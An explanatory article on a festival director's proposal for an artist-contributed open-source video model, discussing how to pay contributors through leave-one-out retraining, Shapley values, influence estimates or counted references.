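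At AltNext, the festival's conference on interactive work, the director Qiu Sheng argued that the future of artists also depends on how the AI industry treats them. He complained that many large models are still black boxes, and that nobody has seriously addressed which works they are trained on or what happens to the copyright.

He proposed an open-source model built from works that artists choose to contribute. Contributors would share the income according to how often the model "cited" their work. Using only contributed works would settle permission at the start. Finding the money to pay contributors would be harder, because people can download an open-source model and run it without paying or reporting what they make. The project would probably need a paid online service or a license that charges commercial users.

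Counting citations is harder still, because a video model doesn't normally look up a particular film when it makes a clip. Training slightly changes a huge number of internal values, and every work in the training data can affect the same ones.

The most direct way to measure a work's influence is to retrain the model without it and compare the results. If *v*(*N*) is the quality of a model trained on the full set of works *N*, the contribution of work *i* is *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*). Measuring every work in a set of a million would take a million extra training runs.

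It can also give an unfair answer. Suppose two photographers contribute nearly identical pictures of a Beijing alley, and either picture alone would add 100 points of quality. If the project removes one, the other still supplies the 100 points, so each photographer appears to have contributed nothing.

A method from game theory called the Shapley value avoids this. It adds the works in every possible order and averages what each one contributes when it is added. Whichever alley picture comes first adds 100 points and the other adds none, so each photographer gets 50. But an exact calculation would need a separate training run for every possible combination of works, and 20 works have more than a million combinations.

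Researchers have developed estimates that need less computation than retraining. They use the changes a work makes to the model during training to predict its effect on a particular result. These estimates can differ from what retraining would show, and artists would have little way to check them. Paying by influence could also encourage people to contribute many copies of popular styles, and artists with unusual styles might earn very little.

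It would be much easier to count how often users deliberately attach a contributed work as a reference. If Wang Ze had chosen an artist's ink-wash painting to guide a scene, the software could have recorded this exactly and paid the artist a fee. Counting references would leave out works that affected a result only through training, so a project would still need another way to pay for those, perhaps an equal fee for every work it accepts.
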